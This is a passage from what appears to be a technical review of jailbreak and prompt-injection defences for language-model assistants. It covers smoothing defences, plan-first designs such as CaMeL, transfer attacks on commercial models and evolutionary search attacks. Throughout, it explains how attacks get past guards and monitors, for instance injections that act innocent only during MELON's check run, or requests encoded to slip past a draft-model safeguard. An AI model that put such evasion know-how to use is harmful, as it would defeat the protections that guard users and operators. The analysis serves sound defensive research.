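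so about 10% of attacks survive ten changes, and the curve levels off at about 4%. Part of that 4% may be scoring error, since Robey and colleagues note that several judges count a model's complaint about garbled text as a jailbreak.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after k or more changes. For GCG on Llama 2 they set k at 6 and $\varepsilon$ at 5%, and calculate that ten copies are typically enough for the defence to succeed 95% of the time. This assumption is more realistic, but a developer has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, so the result is a forecast for similar attacks rather than a guarantee against every attack. They acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or to models larger than the two they tested.

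SmoothLLM also has drawbacks for ordinary users, because it calls the model N times for every prompt and the typos make the model perform worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. On a separate test of following instructions, a variant avoided the loss in performance by answering the unaltered prompt once the vote found no jailbreak.

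### Why rewording escapes

Both defences assume that the harmful request is still there, with something added to it. If the guard classifier for the chatbot that must not name the murderer recognises the question "Who is the murderer?", erase-and-check will catch that question with up to d tokens of gibberish after it. But if a reader asks for a quiz on the last chapter with answers included, deleting tokens won't turn that request into the original question. Adding typos doesn't help much either, because a model can usually understand an ordinary sentence with a few wrong letters.

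PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a request in plain language until the target complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Kumar and colleagues do not certify against changes to the request itself, which they leave to future work.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) offers a certificate of that sort, for a limited number of edited tokens. The method keeps a random k of the N tokens that carry meaning, has a classifier judge what is left, and repeats this many times. If the attacker has changed r tokens, the chance that a random selection contains none of them is

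$$\binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If an attacker changes two tokens in a 20-token request, the chance of avoiding both changes is 55% when the method keeps five tokens and 5% when it keeps 15. But keeping only five leaves the classifier little text for determining what the request means. Rewording the whole request changes most of its words, so it would exceed any limit that such a method could certify.

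Claims that a defence is provable need to be checked against their assumptions. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes a related method that disrupts the prompt and then repairs it, and says that this method also withstands adaptive attacks. MELON's designers also called their defence provable, but attackers later bypassed it.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

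Some researchers have stopped trying to make the model itself resist prompt injection. Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that perfect prevention is impossible inside a standard language model, because trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same computation. If they are right, a model could still have a low failure rate, but a guarantee would have to come from the software around it.

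The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how it works. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send meeting minutes to Bob at the address in his last email. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, fetch the minutes and send them. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A separate, quarantined model reads the email and returns the address, but cannot pass instructions back to the planning model.

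If an attacker hides an instruction in the email to send the payroll file as well, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that fetches that file. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags before every tool call. The policy might block sending a private document to an address that came from an email, or require the user's approval first.

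The system guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, and that any value it influences must pass the policies. This holds for every injection, including ones that completely fool the quarantined model, but it requires a correct interpreter, correct policies and a trustworthy request from the user. A user who pastes in text from a malicious web page breaks the last condition.

Security of this kind reduces utility to some extent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for assistants with tools. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, while an undefended assistant completed 84%. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded against it, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended assistant.

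CaMeL cannot properly handle tasks where untrusted text has to determine the steps. If a user says "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email, and reading it would break the isolation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning and data apart. FIDES, another design, is more flexible because it plans one step at a time and stores what the tools return in variables. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve a risky action, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without thinking.

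The guarantee does not cover some harms. An injection can still make a summary misleading, because this requires no extra tool call. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways to leak private data through side channels. In one, an attacker triggers an error, and whether the program stops reveals something about a hidden value.

### How far anyone has tested these designs

Nasr and colleagues included no plan-first design among their 12 defences, although five of the paper's 14 authors had also worked on CaMeL. They chose the 12 to cover a wide range of techniques, but each depends on how some model responds to hostile text. The most likely reason they left out CaMeL is that their attacks search for text that manipulates a model, and manipulating CaMeL's quarantined model adds no step to the plan. Testing CaMeL would mean looking for bad policies, side channels and harmful uses of permitted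 steps. The failure of all 12 defences is therefore not evidence against CaMeL, but CaMeL has not passed the same test.

Narisetty and colleagues object that developers have tested such systems mainly with fixed attack sets. This matters more for the policies, especially when a language model writes them, than for the claim that an injection can't add a step, because that claim follows from the design.

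They therefore ran an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent doesn't fix a plan in advance, and a language model can widen its permissions during a task. To get this model to allow the harmful action, the attack disguised it as a routine step that the user had already approved. Averaged over three groups of tasks, the standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%.

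The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template and a small model, and they suspect that the gentler wording also made the assistant less likely to obey. In one of the three groups, no attack worked even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this type, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed.

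Two other papers show how much a guarantee depends on where the designer sets its limits. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding assistant that fixes its permissions before it opens any file. An injected instruction cannot extend those permissions, but it can make the assistant misuse them, for example by copying data from a file it is allowed to read into one it is allowed to write. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers several CaMeL-style assistants working together, where an instruction planted in a database can pass from one assistant to another. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the request each assistant receives is trustworthy, which may no longer be true for the second assistant.

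*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that it is enough to permanently withdraw every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the assistant first reads untrusted text. A computer program, Isabelle, has checked the proofs line by line. The result holds however the model behaves, for injections that each attempt one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. It does not cover a model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret, or a tool whose reply depends on what the assistant sends it, which includes any search engine and many other useful tools.

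## Transfer tests on language and vision-language models

To run a transfer test, a tester builds attacks on a surrogate, freezes them and sends them to the defended target. The tester then sends the same attacks to the target with its defence switched off. Suppose 80% of the attacks work on the surrogate and 5% on the defended target. If 60% work on the undefended target, the defence has stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. If only 6% do, the attacks hardly transferred even without the defence, and the test provides almost no evidence about how well the defence works.

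Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research with experiments of its own, define two measures that fit this comparison. Applied to transferred attacks, they are

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nu = \frac{\eta - \eta_d}{\eta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the success rate on the surrogate, $\eta$ the rate on the undefended target and $\eta_d$ the rate on the defended one. The transfer ratio, $\gamma$, shows how much of an attack's strength survives the move to a new model. The defence success rate, $\nu$, shows how much of the remainder the defence removes. In the example, $\nu$ is 92% if the undefended rate is 60%, and 17% if it is 6%.

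Only someone who controls the target can switch its defence off. An outsider who replays attacks on a commercial chatbot measures the combined effect of the model's training, its guard classifiers and any filtering by the provider. Most published transfer rates for commercial models come from outside tests like this, so they measure how well the whole system resisted but cannot identify which part blocked the attacks.

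### Fixed attack sets

A fixed attack set is also a transfer test, with older models as the surrogates. People save a jailbreak because it worked on some model, often one that its developer has since replaced. Replaying the set against a new defence measures how well those old attacks carry over. This takes little effort and lets testers compare many defences on the same attacks. But developers can read the set too, and a model trained on it may refuse those prompts and still accept slightly different ones. Xu and colleagues had a similar worry about HarmBench, the set of harmful requests they used. They ran two extra experiments to check whether newer models did better only because they had been trained on it, and concluded that this could not explain the improvement.

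In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) replayed 2,622 stored prompts on 82 models from 24 providers. Each prompt was the last message of a longer conversation, sent without the earlier messages. Some prompts may have needed those messages to work, so a low success rate could be due to the missing context rather than the model's safety.

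They wanted to avoid running the whole list on every new model. They compared models by how similar their answers were, and predicted a new model's success rate partly from the rates of models that answered like it. With 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full list, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94 (1 is perfect, and guessing would score about 0.25). Even answers to harmless questions helped to predict how vulnerable a model was to harmful ones.

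If models that give similar answers also have similar vulnerabilities, a tester should look for a surrogate that behaves like the target and give less weight to who made it. For defences, Helm and colleagues found that protective text tuned on the model closest in behaviour to the target did better than text tuned on a model from the same provider. They did not test whether the same holds for attacks.

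The choice of attacks also affects the results. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks directly on ten models. LLM-Adaptive, which pushes a model to open its answer by agreeing, succeeded on more than 90% of requests against six of the models, but on 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none against OpenAI's o1-mini. ReNeLLM, which wraps the request in a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 79.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% against o1-mini, so a test using only LLM-Adaptive would have made both models look safe. Neither attack was tuned to a particular defence, and such tuning usually raises success rates further.

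### After the universal suffixes

The best-known transfer result on language models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), in which Zou and colleagues introduced GCG and used it to find nonsense strings that each worked on many harmful requests. They built the strings on open models such as Vicuna and sent them unchanged to commercial ones. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack's success rates at over 85% on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1.

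Those models are long out of date, and much of the threat from that kind of string has passed. A few typos usually stop it from working, as the SmoothLLM results showed. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can also catch it, although in tests by Cai and colleagues such a filter blocked 12% of harmless prompts. Many newer attacks use ordinary language, which makes them hard to distinguish from normal requests with such filters.

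Xu and colleagues measured how well 13 attacks transfer. They built each one on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and replayed it on three others (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). The table shows averages for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | What it does | Average success on the targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | Pushes the model to begin by agreeing | 43.4% | 0.46 |
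| PAP | Uses persuasion | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a harmless-looking task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | Splits the request into pieces | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| BON | Makes many small random edits | 4.1% | 0.42 |
| CipherChat | Writes the request in code | 3.7% | 0.14 |

LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success rate, but lost more than half its effectiveness when transferred. PAP lost very little. Both averages come from target models that have at most 27 billion weights, all published, so they don't show how often the same prompts would work on a leading commercial system.

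Some attacks have a ratio above 1, meaning they worked better on the targets than on the models used to build them. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source model is stricter than the target, since a prompt that fails on the source may still succeed on the target. The ratio can mislead because it becomes very large when an attack hardly works on its source. In the direct tests, DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If prompts built against Claude reached the 11.4% average on other models, their ratio would be over 4, but they would still fail about 89% of the time.

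Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included commercial targets in *JailBound*. They trained a language model to write jailbreak prompts for 169 combinations of harm, setting and type of attack, then improved each prompt on one surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One version of the search favoured prompts that scored well and kept a stable score under small changes, and the other favoured prompts whose score was sensitive to such changes.

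Prompts from the stable search succeeded 16.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those from the sensitive search succeeded 25.5% of the time, an average of 20.8%. With 169 prompts in each group, sampling error alone could move either figure by about six points. An attacker who sent both versions of every prompt would do better than the average, succeeding on at least 25.5% of tasks, and on up to 41.6% if the two versions never worked on the same task.

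The average was 29.5% for GPT-4.1 and 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while six small open models ranged from 41.2% to 60.6%. Wu and colleagues say the commercial models may have done better because of provider-side filtering, their size or their safety training, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. All three commercial models now have successors.

Optimisation on the surrogate accounts for only part of these rates. The unoptimised prompts already succeeded on 16% to 35% of tasks against the six open models, which is about a third to three-fifths of the final rate, depending on the model. The 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also include prompts that would have worked without optimisation.

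Success on the surrogate also predicted transfer poorly. The stable search did better on the surrogate, but the sensitive search did better on every other model. Sharing a maker with the surrogate did not guarantee good transfer either. The average was 41.9% on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model related to the surrogate, and 56.3% on Yi-6B, which is from a different company.

### Changing what a model sees

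A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered photographs so that such models would describe a different photograph of the attacker's choosing. In one example, the models described an altered picture of birds on water as a rusty metal object partly under water. Each pixel could change by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps.

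They first covered parts of each photograph with grey patches and asked an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what was left. This showed which regions affected the description most. They then used gradients from eight open image encoders, programs that turn a picture into numbers, to alter the photograph so that its numbers resembled those of the chosen photograph. They concentrated the changes in the regions that mattered most. They did not query the commercial targets until the final test.

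The test used 100 pairs of photographs for each target. The attack succeeded on 93% of pairs against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. An automated judge compared the target's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen photograph, and counted the attack as successful if their similarity was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three people then rated the same 300 descriptions without seeing the judge's verdicts. By majority vote, they put the success rates at 92%, 79% and 62%, and they agreed with the judge on 93.7% of individual cases, so the high success rates are not mainly due to errors by the judge.

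These results do depend on a generous definition of success, and many of the successes were evidently rough matches. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also built a stronger version of the attack that queries the target to find the important regions. When they raised the threshold for success from 0.3 to 0.7, this version's success rate fell from 97% to 45% on GPT-5, from 85% to 40% on Gemini-3.5-Flash and from 70% to 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the version without queries, Claude's description matched at least one of three keywords for the chosen photograph in 73% of cases, but all three in only 10%.

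The size of the permitted change also mattered. When it was halved, no method tested succeeded on more than 5% of pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results seem to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who looked in 2024 for image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models and failed to find any. Rando and colleagues independently reported the same failure that year. But an image jailbreak is meant to get the model to carry out a harmful request, such as explaining how to build a weapon, whereas the altered photographs only made the model describe the wrong thing. A wrong description can still do damage if, for example, a seller gets a shopping assistant to describe a cracked phone as a new one.

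Making a model drop its refusals is probably also harder than making it give a false description. For a false description, an attacker can make one picture resemble another real picture, which any good image encoder has to represent well enough for the model to describe it. No ordinary photograph makes a model drop its refusals, so the attacker has to find a pattern that disrupts one particular language model, and another model may not react to the same pattern.

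### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why tests have not found image jailbreaks that transfer between models. They argue that attacks can transfer when they change the input, such as the words of a prompt, which every model receives in the same form, but generally do not when they change the internal numbers that one model computes from its input.

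They show this first with a toy model whose output is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Here $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, and $w$ sets how much each one counts. A second model rearranges those numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$, and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{T} w$$

The two changes cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any change to the input does the same damage to both. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ directly to the internal numbers, the first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which are usually different amounts.

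If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack that does most damage to the first model is as likely to push the second the wrong way as the right way. The typical size of its effect on the second, as a share of its effect on the first, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, that is 1.2%.

Real models don't compute identical functions, so changes to the input transfer imperfectly, but Gupta and colleagues still found that they transfer better than changes to a model's internal representations. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the ones attacked, or slightly less often, while changes to internal layers mostly failed to transfer. In language models, they put 80 learned vectors in front of a request, where words would normally go. The vectors jailbroke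 the model they were learned on, but almost never worked on another unless the two models' internal representations were closely aligned.

They also built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others from the same collection. Success rates ranged from zero to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model family. The type of image encoder made little difference. Image jailbreaks had failed to transfer within this collection.

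Gupta and colleagues count image attacks as attacks on internal numbers because, in these systems, an adapter turns a picture into vectors that go straight into the language model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the altered photographs also reached the model as images and transferred well. Whether an image attack transfers seems to depend on whether the models share the feature it exploits. Gupta and colleagues' results fit this, because they got image jailbreaks to transfer between models that represented images in very similar ways.

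Testers may learn nothing about the target from an attack made of raw vectors, even if it does well on the surrogate. Wu and colleagues also searched in vectors, but then replaced each one with the nearest real token, which gave them text they could send to any model. In a separate check, this replacement lowered average success from 37.1% to 30.3%.

Text attacks also vary a great deal in how well they transfer. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests for four open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model.

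Their explanation uses a model's refusal direction. To find it, they average the model's internal numbers over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first. Earlier work had shown that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. If $v$ is the refusal direction, $a$ the model's internal numbers for a request and $a_s$ the numbers for the same request with a suffix, the push of the suffix is

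$$\langle a, v \rangle - \langle a_s, v \rangle$$

A large push means that the suffix has moved the request a long way from where the model tends to refuse.

Suffixes that pushed further away from refusal transferred better, and requests that pointed less towards refusal to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Movement in other directions had a smaller effect, which varied by model. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most about 5% of the variation in whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

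Most of this evidence is correlational, although Ball and colleagues also used it to make existing attacks more successful. Measuring these quantities requires access to a model's internals, so an outsider can't use them to predict how well a suffix will work on a closed commercial model.

Ball and colleagues also compared transfer in both directions between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, the stricter model, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. This pattern fits Xu and colleagues' explanation for ratios above 1. Attacks developed on an easily fooled surrogate may therefore be too weak for the target.

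### Letting a small model answer first

Cai and colleagues use transfer as a defence. A guard classifier that checks only the prompt misses many attacks, and one that checks the answer can't run until the large model has finished. In their safeguard, a very small model first drafts several answers. A guard classifier then checks the prompt with each draft, and the system blocks the prompt if too many drafts look harmful. The user never sees the drafts, so they can be badly written.

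This works only if attacks on large models also affect small ones. Cai and colleagues built attacks on three large models and tested them on six small ones with 125 million to one billion parameters. Harmless prompts almost never produced harmful drafts. Jailbreak prompts often produced some, but a number produced none.

In the main test, the small model wrote 20 drafts, and the system blocked a prompt if at least four of them (more than 15%) were harmful. If the drafts were independent and each had a 30% chance of being harmful, the system would catch the attack 89% of the time. With a 10% chance, it would catch the attack only 13% of the time. An attack therefore has to transfer fairly well before this safeguard is likely to detect it.

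With a draft model of 125 million parameters, the safeguard reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the same guard reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for GCG, the older kind of attack, but under 8% for AutoDAN, an evolutionary attack that produces readable prompts.

The safeguard improved on a guard that read the large model's finished answer by 17.4% on average, but results varied so much between attacks and models that it was not reliably better. It was much faster, detecting each attack in one set in less than a second with drafts, compared with 101.6 seconds when the guard waited for the large model.

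It let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the guard that read only the prompt. But the 2% it blocked is a far larger share than Cunningham and colleagues' guard classifiers refused or flagged on real traffic.

An attacker who knows about the draft model would want a prompt that gets a harmful answer from the large model and harmless drafts from the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this is hard because the two models split text into tokens differently. But the small models they used have published weights, so an attacker can test prompts on them in private without limit. It may also be easier to get around the safeguard by encoding the request. The small model might find it too difficult to decode and write harmless nonsense, while the large model decoded the request and answered it.

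### What a low transfer rate means

SmoothLLM and ensemble adversarial training both lower the success rate of transferred attacks. But a defence that does this can still leave the model vulnerable to attacks that query it directly, as GenAttack showed against a classifier trained with ensemble adversarial training.

Tests that run the attack on the defended model itself are more demanding. Xu and colleagues did this with five defences on two small open models. The best defence was Hidden State Guard, which checks the model's internal activations before the model answers. It cut the success rate by at least 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks, but by less than half for ActorBreaker, which leads up to the request over several turns, and for Multijail, which uses languages other than English.

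A defence's effectiveness also depends on the model it protects. SelfReminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt, reduced LLM-Adaptive's successes by 96% on Llama but only 16% on Mistral, so testing it on just one of these models could be misleading.

A low transfer rate may also mean only that the attack was badly suited to the target. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests, two earlier image attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, succeeded on 96% and 92% of pairs against GPT-5 but on only 9% and 20% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their new attack succeeded on 64% against Claude, also without querying it. When they removed the search for important regions from their stronger version, its success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, so most of Claude's apparent resistance came from attacks changing the wrong parts of the picture.

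A tester can guard against this by using several surrogates, including a strict one and one that behaves like the target, and counting a task as broken if an attack from any of them works. The attacks should also succeed on the undefended target, if the tester has access to it. Wu and colleagues used one surrogate, so the number of tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed is best read as a minimum. Apart from mistakes by the judge, attacks from a second surrogate could only increase that number.

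## Evolutionary search against language-model defences

An evolutionary attack queries the defended system and uses each reply to choose the next attempt, so it can find weaknesses that no surrogate model shares. A transfer attack can't use the target's refusals this way because it is finished before it reaches the target.

Evolutionary attacks on language models repeatedly alter, score and select candidates, as GenAttack did with photographs. The main difference with text is the alteration step. GenAttack could mix the pixels of two pictures, add a little noise and still have a picture, but mixing the words of two sentences usually produces nonsense. Newer attacks therefore use a language model to write better candidates based on earlier ones and their scores.

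AutoDAN, a jailbreak method from 2023, was an early evolutionary attack on language models. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search modelled on breeding. The paper classes AutoDAN as a white-box attack and runs it only against open models. An evolutionary attack is still white-box if the score that guides its search comes from inside the target model.

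A pool that keeps only the highest scorers soon fills with near-copies of one idea, and the search gets stuck if that idea can't be improved. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, sorts candidates into groups by chosen properties and keeps the best one in each group. For example, a baker might keep the best recipe for each combination of flour and baking time. A mediocre rye recipe could survive because it competes only with rye recipes that have a similar baking time, and a later change might make it the best recipe of all.

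### How much feedback helps the attacker

Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of 20 bits (ones and zeros), and after each try it learns how many bits are correct. It starts with a random string, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeps the change if the count goes up. When $w$ bits are still wrong, a random flip corrects one of them with probability $w/20$, so each correction takes $20/w$ tries on average. A random string has about ten wrong bits, so the whole search takes about

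$$20\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{1}\right) \approx 59 \text{ tries.}$$

Now suppose the program receives only a right-or-wrong answer for the whole string. A string with 19 correct bits gets the same answer as a string with none, so the program has no basis for choosing which candidates to keep and can only guess. There are $2^{20}$ possible strings, so random guessing takes about a million tries on average, or half that if the program never repeats a guess.

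Slightly more feedback makes the search far shorter. If the feedback shows separately whether the first ten bits and the last ten bits are right, each half has only 1,024 possibilities. Random guessing then finds both halves in about 1,500 tries.

A developer should therefore be careful about how much a defended system reveals. If a guard classifier returns its confidence that a request is harmful, an attacker who sees it drop from 97% to 91% knows that the last change helped. An error message that identifies which rule a request broke, or whether the guard or the main model refused it, also helps the attacker see which part of the attempt worked. However, hiding such details also withholds them from honest users, who may want to know why a request failed.

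It also has limits, because an attacker can run a private copy of any downloadable guard and read its confidence there. An assistant also has to reply to its users, so an attacker always has some text to learn from.

### The search attack and its feedback

Nasr and colleagues based their search attack on OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves text and code using MAP-Elites. They grouped candidate injections by length and by how different they were from one another. A language model, Gemini-2.5 Pro, wrote new injections based on the attacker's goal and a selection of earlier attempts, some the best so far and others chosen at random. The program then planted each new injection in material the assistant would read, and ran the assistant.

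According to Nasr and colleagues, a yes-or-no score would have reduced the evolutionary search to a random one, and the probabilities that the assistant assigned to its words were not useful either. They instead had a second language model read what the assistant wrote and did, and mark each attempt from 1 to 10. The model writing the injections saw both the mark and the assistant's output, so an assistant that discusses an injected instruction before declining it may help the attacker more than one that ignores it.

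The choice of evolutionary algorithm probably mattered little. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single pool, and MAP-Elites did better in only a few settings.

They used search against eight of the 12 defences and reinforcement learning against the other four. The feedback the attacker received varied between tests.

| Defence | Automated attack | Feedback to the attacker |
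|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MetaSecAlign, MELON | Evolutionary search | The assistant's output, and a mark from a language model |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Evolutionary search | The same, plus the guard's verdict and confidence |
| RPO | Reinforcement learning, and a separate gradient attack | For reinforcement learning: the model's output, the probability of a harmful answer, and a harm classifier's score |
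| Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | The model's output, the probability of a harmful answer, and a harm classifier's score |
| StruQ | Reinforcement learning | The model's output, and the probability of the attacker's chosen phrase |
| Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | The model's output, and the probabilities of the attacker's chosen answer and of the secret key |

Attackers had more information about the four guard classifiers than about the other defences tested by search. The guards' results may therefore overstate the risk for an operator who hides the guard's confidence and uses a guard that attackers can't download.

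### Results on AgentDojo

Nasr and colleagues ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each of which gives the assistant a task from its user and a conflicting one from an attacker. They counted a scenario as unbroken if no injection had worked after 800 queries. The table shows results for two of the four models they used, with Gemini-2.5 Pro first and GPT-5 Mini second in each cell.

| Defence | Fixed-set success | Search success | Median queries | Utility |
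|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 0% | 100% / 75% | 13 / 58 | 74% / 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 0% | 99% / 47% | 14 / 73.5 | 75% / 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 0% | 95% / 69% | 14 / 38 | 73% / 75% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% / 0% | 90% / 81% | 30 / 81 | 39% / 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 0% | 71% / 49% | 46 / 82 | 39% / 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 0% | 94% / 75% | 21 / 45 | 72% / 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 0% | 90% / 56% | 22 / 76 | 59% / 61% |
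| MELON | 0% / 0% | 89% / 71% | 20 / 110 | 58% / 66% |

Success rates are per scenario, and utility is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. The fixed attack set was a single standard template that comes with AgentDojo. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it could not show whether a defence worked on that model. On Gemini, the template never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded against them in 71% and 89% of scenarios respectively.

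The median query count covers only scenarios in which the attack succeeded, so it makes the stronger combinations look easier to break than they were. For PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini, the median is 82 queries, but the attack failed in just over half of the scenarios even after all 800 queries.

MetaSecAlign isn't in the table because it is itself a model, a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The template worked on 35% of scenarios with ordinary Llama and 5% with MetaSecAlign. The search succeeded on 100% of scenarios with ordinary Llama, with a median of 14 queries, and on 96% with MetaSecAlign, with a median of 37. The training therefore slowed the search but prevented very few of its attacks.

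The successful injections used familiar methods, such as encodings, other languages and fake system messages, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. The search apparently did well by finding which known trick worked on a particular target and then refining the wording. A developer can't assume that a defence is safe just because it blocks the published examples of each trick.

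### What resisted, and at what cost

PIGuard resisted the attack best overall, but it made the assistant much less useful. On Gemini, it stopped the attack in 29% of scenarios and reduced utility from 74% to 39%, so the assistant failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise do. On GPT-5 Mini, it cut the attack's success rate from 75% to 49% and utility from 72% to 54%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the guards would stay as resistant if operators tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

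Defences that reduced utility did not always improve security. Protect AI Detector also reduced Gemini's utility to 39%, but the search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios. PromptGuard had almost no effect on utility or the attack.

GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than Gemini with every defence and with none, so the choice of model mattered more than most of the added protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, especially if the attacker ran several searches in parallel. That is plausible, since they ran only one search per scenario and results varied a lot between runs. But they found that progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so running each search for longer might not help much.

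The study concludes that defensive prompts such as Spotlighting leave a model no more robust than an undefended one. That is roughly true for Gemini, but Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without lowering utility. A gap that large over 80 scenarios is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Spotlighting is still weak protection, and participants in the study's human contest also got past it.

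Small differences in the table mean little, because with 80 scenarios, sampling error alone can move a success rate by about ten points. The success rate for Protect AI Detector, which appears to make GPT-5 Mini easier to attack, is also not fully comparable with the others. This guard sometimes misclassified the secret that an attacker wanted to steal as an attack and deleted it, and Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks from its success rate.

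Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other plan-first designs because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where untrusted text influences what the assistant does.

### How the search got past MELON

MELON compares a run on the user's request with a run on a neutral request to summarise. This assumes that an injection strong enough to take over the assistant will do so whatever the user asked.

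An attacker can defeat MELON with an injection that takes effect in only one of the runs. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search found enough of these by chance to succeed in 76% of scenarios, even though it had no information that MELON was in use. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model a full description of the defence. The attacking model soon began to write injections that told the assistant to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

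Keeping the neutral request secret, or changing it every time, would make such conditions harder to write but would not fully solve the problem. One of the injections that worked on Gemini also named the kind of request the real user was making, and anyone who plants an injection in a calendar entry can guess that the user will ask about the event.

### Reinforcement learning

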